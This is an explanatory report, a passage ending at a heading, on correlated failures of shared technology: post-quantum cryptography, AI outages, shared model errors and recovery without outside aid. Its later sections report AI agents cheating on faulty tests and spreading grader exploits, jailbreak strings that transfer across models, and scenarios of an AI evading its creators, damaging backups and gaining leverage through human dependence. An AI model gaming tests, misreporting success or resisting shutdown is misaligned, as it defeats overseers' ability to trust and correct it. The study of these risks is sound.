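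The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because the NSA had never approved those curves under its current rules for the systems it was addressing. It is more telling that the NSA now accepts a widely available method that combines old and new algorithms, which Valsorda says it previously advised against. That suggests the agency is in a hurry, though it does not show which algorithm is at risk.

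*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and that he told people to assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) recounts that he then retreated to recommending the NSA's guidelines. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Most organisations therefore have to plan their repairs without knowing which part of their encryption is weak.

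### Everyone needs the same specialists

*Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that agencies in the United States, Britain and Australia all called for a faster change. Nobody has reported a failure caused by the undisclosed weakness, but it has already created a shared demand for repairs. No country can expect to borrow engineers from a neighbour that uses different encryption and so has no repairs to make.

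Much of the repair can be done once and copied to many users. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, promised to help move the internet to post-quantum encryption. When one of them updates a browser or a cloud service, millions of customers get the protection without hiring anyone. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get the improvement.

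The remaining work is harder to share. Valsorda explains that systems for checking identity are secure only once they no longer trust any certificate based on a weak algorithm. If a company replaces 99 of its 100 certificates but a machine still accepts the last one, an attacker who can forge it can get in. Staff therefore have to find every place the company uses the old algorithms, including in products it bought years ago.

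Some equipment cannot be updated. The NSA told operators to decide what to do about such devices, and warned that buying more of them could lead to expensive hardware replacement. For a controller built into a pump or substation, recovery would again depend on factories, deliveries and crews. New software also cannot protect messages that an adversary has already recorded and may decrypt later.

Poorer organisations may have to wait longest to replace their encryption. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), Chris Hickman of Keyfactor said that operators of critical infrastructure may lack the money or staff to move quickly. Keyfactor sells tools for this work, so he has a commercial interest, but hospitals had the same problem when they competed for nurses in 2021.

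The main advantage over the CrowdStrike failure is that organisations have time to replace their encryption. Britain wants its highest-priority systems changed by the end of 2030, so specialists can finish one organisation and move to the next, as line crews did between Hurricanes Harvey and Irma. If someone published an attack next month that required few resources, thousands of organisations would want the same specialists in the same week. Soghoian worries that panic could cause a similar rush even without an attack, and that hasty changes could take important systems down.

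### Mutual aid for cyber incidents

Governments and industries have begun to copy the mutual aid that fire services and utilities use. Such aid worked in Texas in August 2019, when ransomware hit 23 local governments at once, most of them small, through a technology contractor they shared. State agencies, the National Guard and university specialists sent teams, and within a week every site had moved from emergency response to recovery. The helpers were not customers of that contractor, so the attack could not reach them the same way.

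American electricity companies set up a scheme called Cyber Mutual Assistance after hackers blacked out part of Ukraine in December 2015. Members can ask one another for specialists, and lending is voluntary, as it is for line crews. A utility two states away from a hurricane knows it is safe. But after an attack on control software used by both the lender and the utility asking for help, the lender's engineers would have to check their own systems first, and might be reluctant to leave even if they found nothing.

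Some states also have volunteer teams, such as the Michigan Cyber Civilian Corps. Most of the volunteers work in security for companies or public bodies. They can help when a single town's network fails. In a failure as widespread as CrowdStrike's, many of their employers would need them, just as hospitals needed the doctors who served in the National Guard in 2020.

The European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act, which took effect in February 2025, created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security companies contracted in advance to respond to serious incidents. National authorities request help from the reserve, which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs with €36 million over three years.

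Its designers expected several countries to ask for help at once. The law ranks competing requests by factors including the severity of the incident, the importance of the organisations affected and the risk of it spreading. EMAC has no such rule. However, ranking requests only determines who waits and does not add responders.

At an assumed €1,500 a day per responder, a year's share of the budget buys 8,000 days of work, or 800 people for ten days. Maersk alone had up to 200 consultants at its recovery centre, so the reserve could support about four ten-day recoveries of that size a year. The contractors' private customers would also need them during the same ten days.

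## Whether AI systems in different places would fail together

A hospital in Lyon and a bank in Chicago may use AI products with different names that send every question to the same company's model. A fault in that model would affect both at once, much as one CrowdStrike file crashed computers from Sydney to New York. Researchers use the term "model monoculture" for many organisations relying on the same AI model, or on different models that make the same mistakes. Most of the evidence concerns large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions, write code and, increasingly, carry out tasks.

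### Three kinds of failure

An outage is the easiest failure to notice because the service stops responding. Work resumes once engineers restore it or users switch to another service.

Wrong answers from a service that is still running are harder to notice than an outage. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Anthropic's AI model Claude give worse answers, according to a company statement that Willison (2025) quotes. Even after engineers fix such a fault, people who relied on the answers have to work out which ones were wrong and what they did as a result.

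An AI system can also act against its users' intentions. The danger is greatest with agents, which are AI systems that run programs, send messages or change files with little supervision. An agent that cheats on a task may report that it succeeded. Its owners have to discover the cheating, stop the agent and undo its work. Restarting it quickly, as they would aim to do after an outage, would be a mistake.

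### Outages in 2025 and 2026

AI services often go down, but seldom for more than a few hours. Most of the times in the table below for 3 September 2026 come from Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap*, and the length of Grok's outage comes from eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. The times for 23 November come from IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026).

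| Date | What failed | Duration | Cause the company gave | Where users could turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | ChatGPT and other OpenAI services | More than 10 hours | Operating-system update on its servers | Other AI companies |
| 20 October 2025 | Amazon's cloud region in Virginia | About 15 hours | Fault in the system that directs traffic to a database | Services hosted elsewhere |
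| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare, a network that many websites use | About 3 hours for most traffic, 6 in all | Oversized file | Services that did not use Cloudflare |
| 23 July 2026 | OpenAI services | 6 hours 42 minutes | Network maintenance at a supplier | Other AI companies |
| 3 September 2026 | Claude | 2 hours 50 minutes | Infrastructure issue | Gemini, and ChatGPT at times |
| 3 September 2026 | Grok | 3 hours 37 minutes | Outage at a computing centre in Memphis | Gemini, and ChatGPT at times |
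| 3 September 2026 | ChatGPT | 34 minutes to the fix, 2 hours 12 minutes to the all-clear | Routing error | Gemini |
| 23 November 2026 | Claude, in all its main versions | 1 hour 18 minutes | None published | Other AI companies |

Many of these outages were partial, so some requests failed while others went through. They were also frequent. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reports that the disruption of 25 July 2026 was OpenAI's fourth in four days, on a platform with 900 million weekly users.

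Cloudflare's 2025 outage is the clearest case of rival AI services failing from one cause. Cloudflare carries traffic between users and a large share of the world's websites, which at the time included those of ChatGPT and Claude. It sent its machines a file too big for their software, which crashed. A company that subscribed to both services as a precaution could have lost access to both.

A faulty update can also disable all of one company's products at once. In one incident, OpenAI made a configuration change that was incompatible with the version of an internal service already in use. ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API that connects other companies' products to OpenAI's models all produced errors.

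According to OpenAI (2026), its outage of 23 July 2026 began when a supplier's maintenance system extended routine work to more network devices than intended, which cut traffic into and out of one region. About an hour later, OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic to other regions, which depended on the same supplier. The supplier's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic then switched on in additional regions and blocked traffic there too.

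### The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within 80 minutes of one another. Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*, counted more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India. Most users do not file a complaint, so many more were probably affected.

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to its "compute partners" for the outage in Memphis, as Bell (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*. Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. The trouble with Anthropic's Claude also began within minutes of Grok's, so a shared cause is plausible for those two, though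 Anthropic also uses computers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation that any of the three outages were linked.

Some people suggested that users leaving Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. The timing fits, but OpenAI blamed a routing error instead.

Users with accounts at several companies could keep working for most of the morning. ChatGPT began to fail 77 minutes after Claude did, and OpenAI applied a fix 34 minutes later but then recorded another period of errors. Some users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but Google had not confirmed an outage when Walker (2026) wrote *Widespread AI outage underway*. Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), a status page from a university that uses both Claude and OpenAI's models, listed Claude as working normally while OpenAI was still recovering.

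Switching works only if the remaining providers have enough spare computing capacity. Suppose three providers each have 100 units of capacity and use 80. If one fails, its customers need 80 units, but the other two providers can spare only 20 each, so half the displaced work has to wait. At this level of use, the remaining providers can take on all the displaced work only if no more than 20% of total capacity fails, and here a third has failed.

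### One model behind many products

When many products use one model, its wrong answers appear in all of them. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable. According to prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, OpenAI attributed this to changes in how it rewarded the model during training, including a new use of users' up and down votes. The company also admitted it had no specific test for the problem. It withdrew the update within days, and users of other companies' models were unaffected.

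Asking the same model several times does little to catch its mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this on rough estimates of unknown quantities. Averaging the answers of 30 copies of a small model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the copies' errors had been independent and unbiased, averaging would have reduced it by at least 74%. Averaging cancelled out the copies' random errors, but not the misjudgement they all shared.

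### When two models are wrong about the same case

A second company's model is a better check, but only to the extent that it errs on different cases. Suppose a hospital has two models judge whether each prescription is safe, and each is wrong on 5% of prescriptions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of prescriptions (5% of 5%). If the second model is also wrong on 60% of the prescriptions the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 3%, twelve times as many.

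Testing each model separately would not reveal that they share errors, because each is still right 95% of the time. A pharmacist who reviews every prescription on which the models disagree would see 95% of the first model's mistakes if the errors were independent, but only 40% with the shared errors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. For two models with the same error rate p and a correlation ρ between their errors, it becomes:

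Both wrong = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The hospital's 3% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58 between the two models' errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity as well as their text. By one of their methods, errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. At the hospital's error rate, two models from the same family would both be wrong on 2.0% of prescriptions, and two from different families on 1.5%. Choosing a different family would remove about a quarter of the shared errors, but there would still be six times as many as if the models' errors were independent.

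The benefit of pairing models from different families was even smaller in the actual tests. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. Another method slightly reversed the result, with 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest followed from how often each model was wrong. More accurate models can therefore reduce shared errors even if their errors stay just as correlated. If both of the hospital's models halved their error rates, the share of prescriptions that both got wrong would also roughly halve.

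### Do stronger models err more alike?

Two large studies from 2025 found that different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On the second leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. (The 60% in the hospital example is instead how often the second model is wrong when the first is.) Models from the same company or of similar size agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for those similarities.

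*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Its measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy, since two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

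Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the shared errors, because two good models that give the same correct answer are both marked wrong when the key is wrong. Both studies also used mainly multiple-choice questions, and developers have since replaced the strongest models tested.

Newer models still share many errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. An estimate based on the overlap between pairs of models was only about 2%, so measuring pairs can underestimate how often all the models fail together. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Any mistakes in the answer key would inflate the 5.2% figure.

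At least one model was right on the other 95% of problems, but users have to know which model to believe. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions, while a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong answer often won the vote.

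AI judges on a panel can fail together, like members of an insurance pool who share a risk. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families gave about as much information as two independent judges, and did not meaningfully outperform the best of the nine. *SynthAVE* (2026) calculated that its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still outperformed each of them. Adding models can therefore help, but far less than adding the same number of independent judges would.

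AI systems also tend to make similar forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody expects makes every sensible forecaster wrong.

Shared judgements also affect people who seek a second chance elsewhere. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have missed out. Some of those 20% may have been poor candidates whom any competent recruiter would reject, so the gap does not measure unfair rejections alone. But an applicant whom one model wrongly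 rejects is less likely to get an interview elsewhere than if the employers' models judged independently.

### Attacks that work on several models

An attacker can make several models fail if the same text works on all of them. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used small, freely available models to find strings of odd characters that made those models answer harmful requests. The strings also worked on larger models from other developers. In the attack's best results, GPT-3.5 complied with about 88% of the requests, GPT-4 with 54% and Claude 2 with 2%.

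Developers have since replaced all three models, so those rates do not apply to current ones. They still show that an attack that defeated one company's safeguards barely worked on another's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) nevertheless lists transferable attacks among the reasons that buying from several vendors is not enough. Another is poisoned training data, which can affect every developer that uses the same public text. With such attacks, an attacker could choose a day to cause wrong answers or unwanted actions in many organisations at once.

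### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that just returned the answer the test expected. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the fault.

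When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance may act as permission, but that agents can also learn a working method from the record of a rejected cheat.

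Agents could also start cheating without an example to follow. In the first round of teamwork, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated after reading a sentence saying that any code that passed the tests would be accepted. In a follow-up experiment without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents (about 6%) cheated.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends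 heavily on the task.

Whether an agent copies a cheat also depends on the model. About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a user cannot assume that one company's models will always resist.

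The experiments do not show that cheating would spread between organisations. Agents at the Lyon hospital and the Chicago bank could copy each other only through something they both read, such as a public code library. Seeing an accepted cheat also had less effect when a new agent took over. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent continued from written notes alone, the rates were 39% and 32%.

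Similar behaviour has appeared outside Vaid's tests. tbreak, a technology site, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a group of agents solved 37 problems honestly before one found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library and helped the agents clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected but had no way to stop it.

In another 2026 incident, agents found exploits that other agents had left on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have spread a method without changing what they were trying to do.

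### How much protection variety gives

Competition between AI companies is a strong defence against outages. No outage so far has disabled all the main providers for long, and even on 3 September 2026 ChatGPT had serious problems for only about half an hour before the first fix. A customer with accounts at two companies is well protected if the companies use separate clouds and networks and the customer's software can work with either one.

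The record is short, however, and AI developers share some dependencies besides cloud providers. Most use Nvidia's chips, so a serious fault in the chips' software could affect many of them, as prue points out. Google runs Gemini largely on chips it designed itself, which makes it less likely that such a fault would cause every system to fail.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer another protection against outages. A hospital that had installed one on its own computers could have kept using it through every outage in the table. It would have had to buy the computers beforehand, and a model small enough to run on them might not be able to do the hardest work. Local copies give less protection against shared mistakes. All 15 models that Gorbett and colleagues tested were open-weight, and their errors still overlapped. A developer that finds a dangerous fault also cannot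 withdraw copies from machines it does not control.

Keeping an older version of a model protects against a bad update such as GPT-4o's, but not against a failure in infrastructure that both versions share. On 23 November 2026, errors affected Claude's Fable, Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Mythos models at the same time.

Using different models protects against wrong answers only where the models' mistakes differ, and organisations can measure that on their own cases before they rely on a second model. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends adding checks of a different kind, such as fixed rules or human review, because when several systems checking the same work share a mistake, it looks like agreement and nobody raises an alarm. An outage tracker would not record such a mistake, so the long run of short outages is no evidence that models seldom make the same mistake at the same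 time.

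## Recovering from a widespread AI failure without outside help

After a hurricane, a flooded hospital can send its patients to one that didn't flood. If the AI systems that hospitals relied on failed in every region at once, no hospital could offer that kind of help, and something else would have to do the AI's work until engineers repaired it. The possible substitutes are other companies' models, older versions, models on local computers, organisations that use little AI, and people working by hand.

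### Substitutes for a failed AI system

| Substitute | How soon it could take over | How much work it could carry | What could disable it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | Minutes, if the customer has an account and has tested the switch | As much as that company's spare computers allow | A fault in a shared cloud, network or chip, an attack that works on both models, or shared mistakes |
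| An older version of the same model | Minutes to hours, if the company has kept it | Up to the full load | An infrastructure failure, or a flaw older than the update |
| An open-weight model on local computers | Minutes if installed, weeks or more if the user must buy computers | As much as those computers can run | A power cut, shared mistakes or poisoned training data |
| An organisation that uses little AI | At once for its own customers, much later for other people's | Its ordinary spare capacity | Suppliers that rely on the failed AI |
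| People working by hand | Minutes with practice and paper forms, months if they must learn the job | Usually part of the load | Lost skills, too few staff, or records that only the AI can search |

An older version is the best substitute after a bad update. It can run on the computers that the faulty version was using, so it needs no spare capacity, and the company can restore it for all its customers at about the same time. Switching to another company is harder on a large scale because the other company needs spare capacity. In the earlier example of three providers that each used 80% of their capacity, the others could fully replace a failed provider only if it handled no more than a fifth of the total.

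A local model helps mainly those who installed it before the failure, because afterwards thousands of organisations would order the same chips from a few manufacturers at once, much as hospitals did with masks in 2020.

An organisation that uses little AI is the closest match to a region that a storm missed. A bank with staffed branches could keep serving its own customers, but it could not easily take on another bank's customers because it doesn't hold their records. The bank may also depend on AI indirectly, through its payment processor or telephone company.

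Any of these substitutes could cover an outage. Wrong answers are harder to deal with, because a second model may give the same ones. If an AI system is acting against its users, an older version of it might do the same, so people and simpler software are safer substitutes.

### How much organisations depend on AI

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, cites a Deloitte survey of companies worldwide that already use AI. Almost a quarter made at least moderate use of AI agents, and only one in five had a mature system for governing them. The rest, more than three-quarters, made less use of agents, so they could probably keep working without them.

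But the survey measured use, which can be quite different from dependence. A company that uses AI for hundreds of small tasks might hardly miss it, while one that uses it only to plan deliveries might be unable to send out a lorry without it. A better test of dependence is whether staff can still do a job with the AI switched off, and for how long.

### What first responders would do

Some evidence on that question comes from American emergency services, although it concerns technology in general rather than AI. For *Over-reliant and underprepared*, Connor, Crooks and Shandler (2026) interviewed senior officials at eight fire, ambulance and emergency management agencies, each serving about 200,000 to 10 million people. They asked the officials how they would handle a terrorist attack in which false reports drew crews away, bogus calls flooded the 911 line, and someone jammed radios at the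 scene.

All eight agencies had some plan to keep working. Six officials said that dispatchers, who take emergency calls and send out crews, could switch to pen and paper. Three had already been through 911 outages and felt ready for another. One recalled that responders "just went out, found people, and rescued them" when a natural disaster knocked out most communications equipment.

The manual methods were weaker than the plans suggested. Officials at three agencies said newer staff did not know them. When ransomware disabled one agency's dispatch software, its dispatchers went back to paper, but an official there doubted that any of them had ever used the old card system. At another agency, veteran fire officers got out a dusty manual to show the newcomers. Four officials had discussed worst-case scenarios, but only two agencies had written procedures as a result, and only one had practised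 for losing its technology during an emergency.

When ransomware hit a company whose software schedules emergency staff, four of the eight agencies had to fall back on pen and paper. One of them got by with old material that it had been due to destroy within months. It still had that material by luck, just as Maersk still had a copy of its directory after NotPetya.

Two officials said they would rely on mutual aid and partner agencies in their worst case. That help is likely to come if the failure is local, but neighbouring agencies that use the same supplier may need extra dispatchers themselves.

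Connor and colleagues conclude that the agencies are ready for short failures but would probably struggle with long ones. Eight interviews cannot represent more than 78,000 American agencies, especially since all eight agencies were in the South or West and most served large urban areas. The officials also described what they expected to happen, and people tend to be optimistic about plans they have never used.

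### Do people lose the skills they hand over to AI?

Most of the dispatchers couldn't use cards because they had never learned how, not because they had forgotten. Researchers have found signs of both problems among people who use AI.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish medical centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a heavier workload or a change in the patients could explain some of the fall.

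Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved more problems during practice, but on an exam without AI they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. This suggests that organisations can use AI without losing the skills they would need if it failed, as long as they choose tools and training with that in mind.

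Skills might also hold up for years and then drop suddenly. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulates a society in which people feel moderate pressure to adopt the technology that others use. On scales that run up to 1, human capability stays above 0.80 as long as AI capability is below 0.80. It falls fastest when AI capability is about 0.85, where a rise of 0.01 lowers human capability by about 0.12. A threshold like this appeared in every version the researchers tried, though at different levels. The drop follows from the rules they chose, so it does not predict when, or whether, real skills would collapse. But if real skills behave this way, surveys taken before the threshold was reached would give little warning.

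### A dispatch centre working on paper

Suppose a dispatch centre uses an AI system to take down emergency calls, rank them and choose an ambulance. It receives 24 calls an hour, or about 210,000 a year, slightly more than the busiest agency in the interview study reported. With the AI, each call takes a dispatcher five minutes, so the calls keep two dispatchers busy. The centre has three on duty.

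One morning the AI at a dispatch centre fails, and the centre's three dispatchers have to handle calls on paper, at twelve minutes each. Together they can handle 15 calls an hour, but 24 come in, so the queue grows by nine every hour. The centre needs five dispatchers to keep up.

If only this centre has lost its AI, its neighbours can send two people or answer some of the calls themselves. If each affected centre needs two extra dispatchers (d = 2) and every two unaffected centres can spare one between them (s = 0.5), the break-even formula gives a share of 20%. Above that share, there are too few spare dispatchers to help every affected centre, and if all centres lose their AI, there are none.

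The centre then has to get more work from its own staff. With thirteen dispatchers working 40-hour weeks, it can keep three on duty around the clock. With 60-hour weeks, it can keep between four and five on duty, who can handle about 23 calls an hour. This is almost enough, and the centre can make up the difference by postponing calls that seem minor. If it postpones a quarter of all calls, 18 an hour remain, which the dispatchers can keep up with. Some postponed calls will turn out to be urgent, so the centre avoids collapse partly by giving some callers worse care.

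The centre's workload also depends on other organisations. If hospitals have lost the same AI, their staff take longer to admit each patient. Ambulances then wait outside, so dispatchers have fewer to send.

### When a copied fix is enough

The centre might need to work this way for only a few hours. COVID-19 exhausted nurses and used up masks for months, and a severe solar storm could burn out transformers that take years to replace. But an AI outage may leave staff, buildings and computers unharmed. Once the developer's engineers find the fault, they can fix it on their own servers. Customers then get the working model back without technicians having to go from desk to desk, as many did after the CrowdStrike failure.

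The sceptics' strongest practical argument is that these failures are short. The longest outage described in the previous section lasted about 15 hours, and an organisation that can manage for a day hardly needs outside aid. A worldwide failure of that length would be expensive, and some people could die because help came late, but most organisations would be working normally within the week.

### When a copied fix is not enough

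Recovery takes longer if the AI has filled an organisation's records with errors before anyone notices. Jackson gives the example of a power cut caused by AI. Responders would have to shut down the AI and then clear "information debris" out of the power company's management systems, even if there were no fallen trees to remove.

Suppose an AI agent processed 10,000 orders a day for 30 days and got 1% of them wrong. To find the 3,000 errors, staff have to check all 300,000 orders. At two minutes each, that takes 10,000 hours, or 25 people working full-time for ten weeks. The developer can send every customer the same corrected model, but each customer has different records and has to check its own. Outside aid would help, but after a worldwide failure every customer would need it at the same time. Another AI could do much of the checking if it does not make the same mistakes.

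The repair may also need AI. Engineers who use a model to write and test software would have to repair it without its help, which would slow them down. An AI developer could prepare by keeping an older model and written instructions on a network that does not rely on the service being repaired, and by keeping engineers who can work from those instructions, much as grid operators keep some plants ready for a black start.

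The speed of AI agents makes recovery harder. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose work Jackson applies to AI, argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. People can usually contain these accidents if there is slack, such as spare time or another way to do the job. But agents often act faster than people can follow, and companies that use them to save money may also remove the slack.

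The hardest case is an AI system that works against the people trying to stop it. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a loss of control in which an AI evades its creators and acquires resources by itself. Responders could not fix such a system by sending out an update, because copies might be running on computers they did not know about. The system might also damage backups, as NotPetya did. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that researchers have written a great deal about preventing a loss of control but very little about responding to one. He proposes a framework in which responders contain the system and then neutralise it, while infrastructure and institutions prepared beforehand limit the harm.

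Containing a widespread AI failure could also cause damage. Jackson points out that many customers may share a data centre, and its operator may be unable to tell which customer's AI is causing the trouble. Shutting down the whole building would also cut off the other customers, some of whom may be running hospitals or water systems.

### How dependence could make a takeover easier

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. Some researchers fear that such systems could take control from people, and that this would be easier if people depended on them so much that switching them off would do too much harm.

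*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that competition makes societies increasingly dependent on AI. Companies that let AI guide their decisions outpace those that refuse, and a country that removed AI from its armed forces would be weaker than its rivals. As operations speed up, people need still more AI to keep pace. Eventually, switching AI off would be technically possible but ruinous, like shutting down the power grid.

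People also become less able to take work back from AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a spiral in which people who rely on AI lose skill and confidence, and so rely on it more. Society could become practically unable to go back, even if everyone saw the danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that an organisation may keep the legal right and the physical means to stop a system, yet find that it has no workable alternative.

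A simple model shows how outside aid affects this choice. Suppose officials suspect that an AI system is dangerous. If p is the probability that they are right, H the harm it would do if left running, and C the cost of switching it off, they should switch it off when:

p × H > C

C is the daily loss without the system multiplied by the number of days until substitutes take over. Let H be 1,000 and the daily loss 10. If unaffected regions can help restore services in one day, C is 10, and officials should act once p exceeds 1%. If nobody can help and recovery takes 20 days, C is 200, and they should wait until p exceeds 20%. The system is equally dangerous in both cases, but the threshold for acting is 20 times as high without outside aid.

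Officials would probably have no reliable estimate of p. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis because there are no comparable past events or precise models to calculate them from. That weakens any claim that a takeover is likely. It also means officials would be arguing over a guess, while the harm from a shutdown would be plain to everyone.

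Dependence on AI could also change how a misaligned system behaves. As long as people can recover from a general failure of automation, a system that seeks influence gains little by turning on them, because they can shut it down and manage without it. Once they can no longer recover, it has less reason to cooperate. A war or a large cyberattack could trigger a crisis, because people would then have to rely on AI in untested conditions.

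Sceptics can reply that a general collapse would hurt the AI systems too, because data centres need electricity, chips and maintenance workers. The most influential systems would have the most to lose, so they might restrain one another. A takeover would also require many systems with different owners to act together. This is a good argument as long as AI depends on people for its upkeep and the systems have different aims, but it is weaker if most of them are copies of one model.

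Another reply is that dependence on AI may be good for people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that an aligned AI could make better decisions than selfish and incompetent humans, and could give people more effective control over events. If so, refusing to hand over decisions could be a serious mistake. But people would need to know that the AI was aligned, and its work becomes harder to check once nobody else can do it.

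### The reply that societies adapt

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of a gradual loss of human control leave out how people would respond. In the two accounts he examines closely, he finds only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people in real societies interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, which can slow, redirect or reverse a trend.

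He does not expect this to be peaceful. People act on what they believe, so a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. In an AI failure, for example, customers who lost trust in a service that still worked might all leave it at once and overload the others.

The essay *AI as Normal Technology* offers a more practical version of the reply. It advocates resilience, which means taking steps beforehand to limit the harm when something goes wrong. It recommends early warning systems, technical expertise in government and defences against known risks, all of which would be useful whether AI develops quickly or slowly.

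The argument that societies would recover from a widespread AI failure rests largely on past recoveries, but the recoveries from Katrina, Sandy, the Spanish blackout and NotPetya all had outside aid. They show that societies with unharmed neighbours recover well, but the argument depends on societies also recovering when every region fails at once.

COVID-19 is better evidence for the sceptics, because it reached almost every country and supplies still recovered. But even then, China, the largest supplier of masks, could help. Portugal also began restarting its grid alone, though it later received power from Spain.

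Jedlička's argument does not depend on such recoveries, because people can resist a technology before it fails if they have enough warning. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers whether people could deal with problems as they emerge, and warns that by the time the risk of a takeover is apparent, it may be too late. By then, powerful AI systems or people would be working to bring the takeover about. Pushback is therefore most likely to succeed against harms that build up publicly, such as job losses, and least likely against a system that hides what it is doing.

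### How long people would have to adapt

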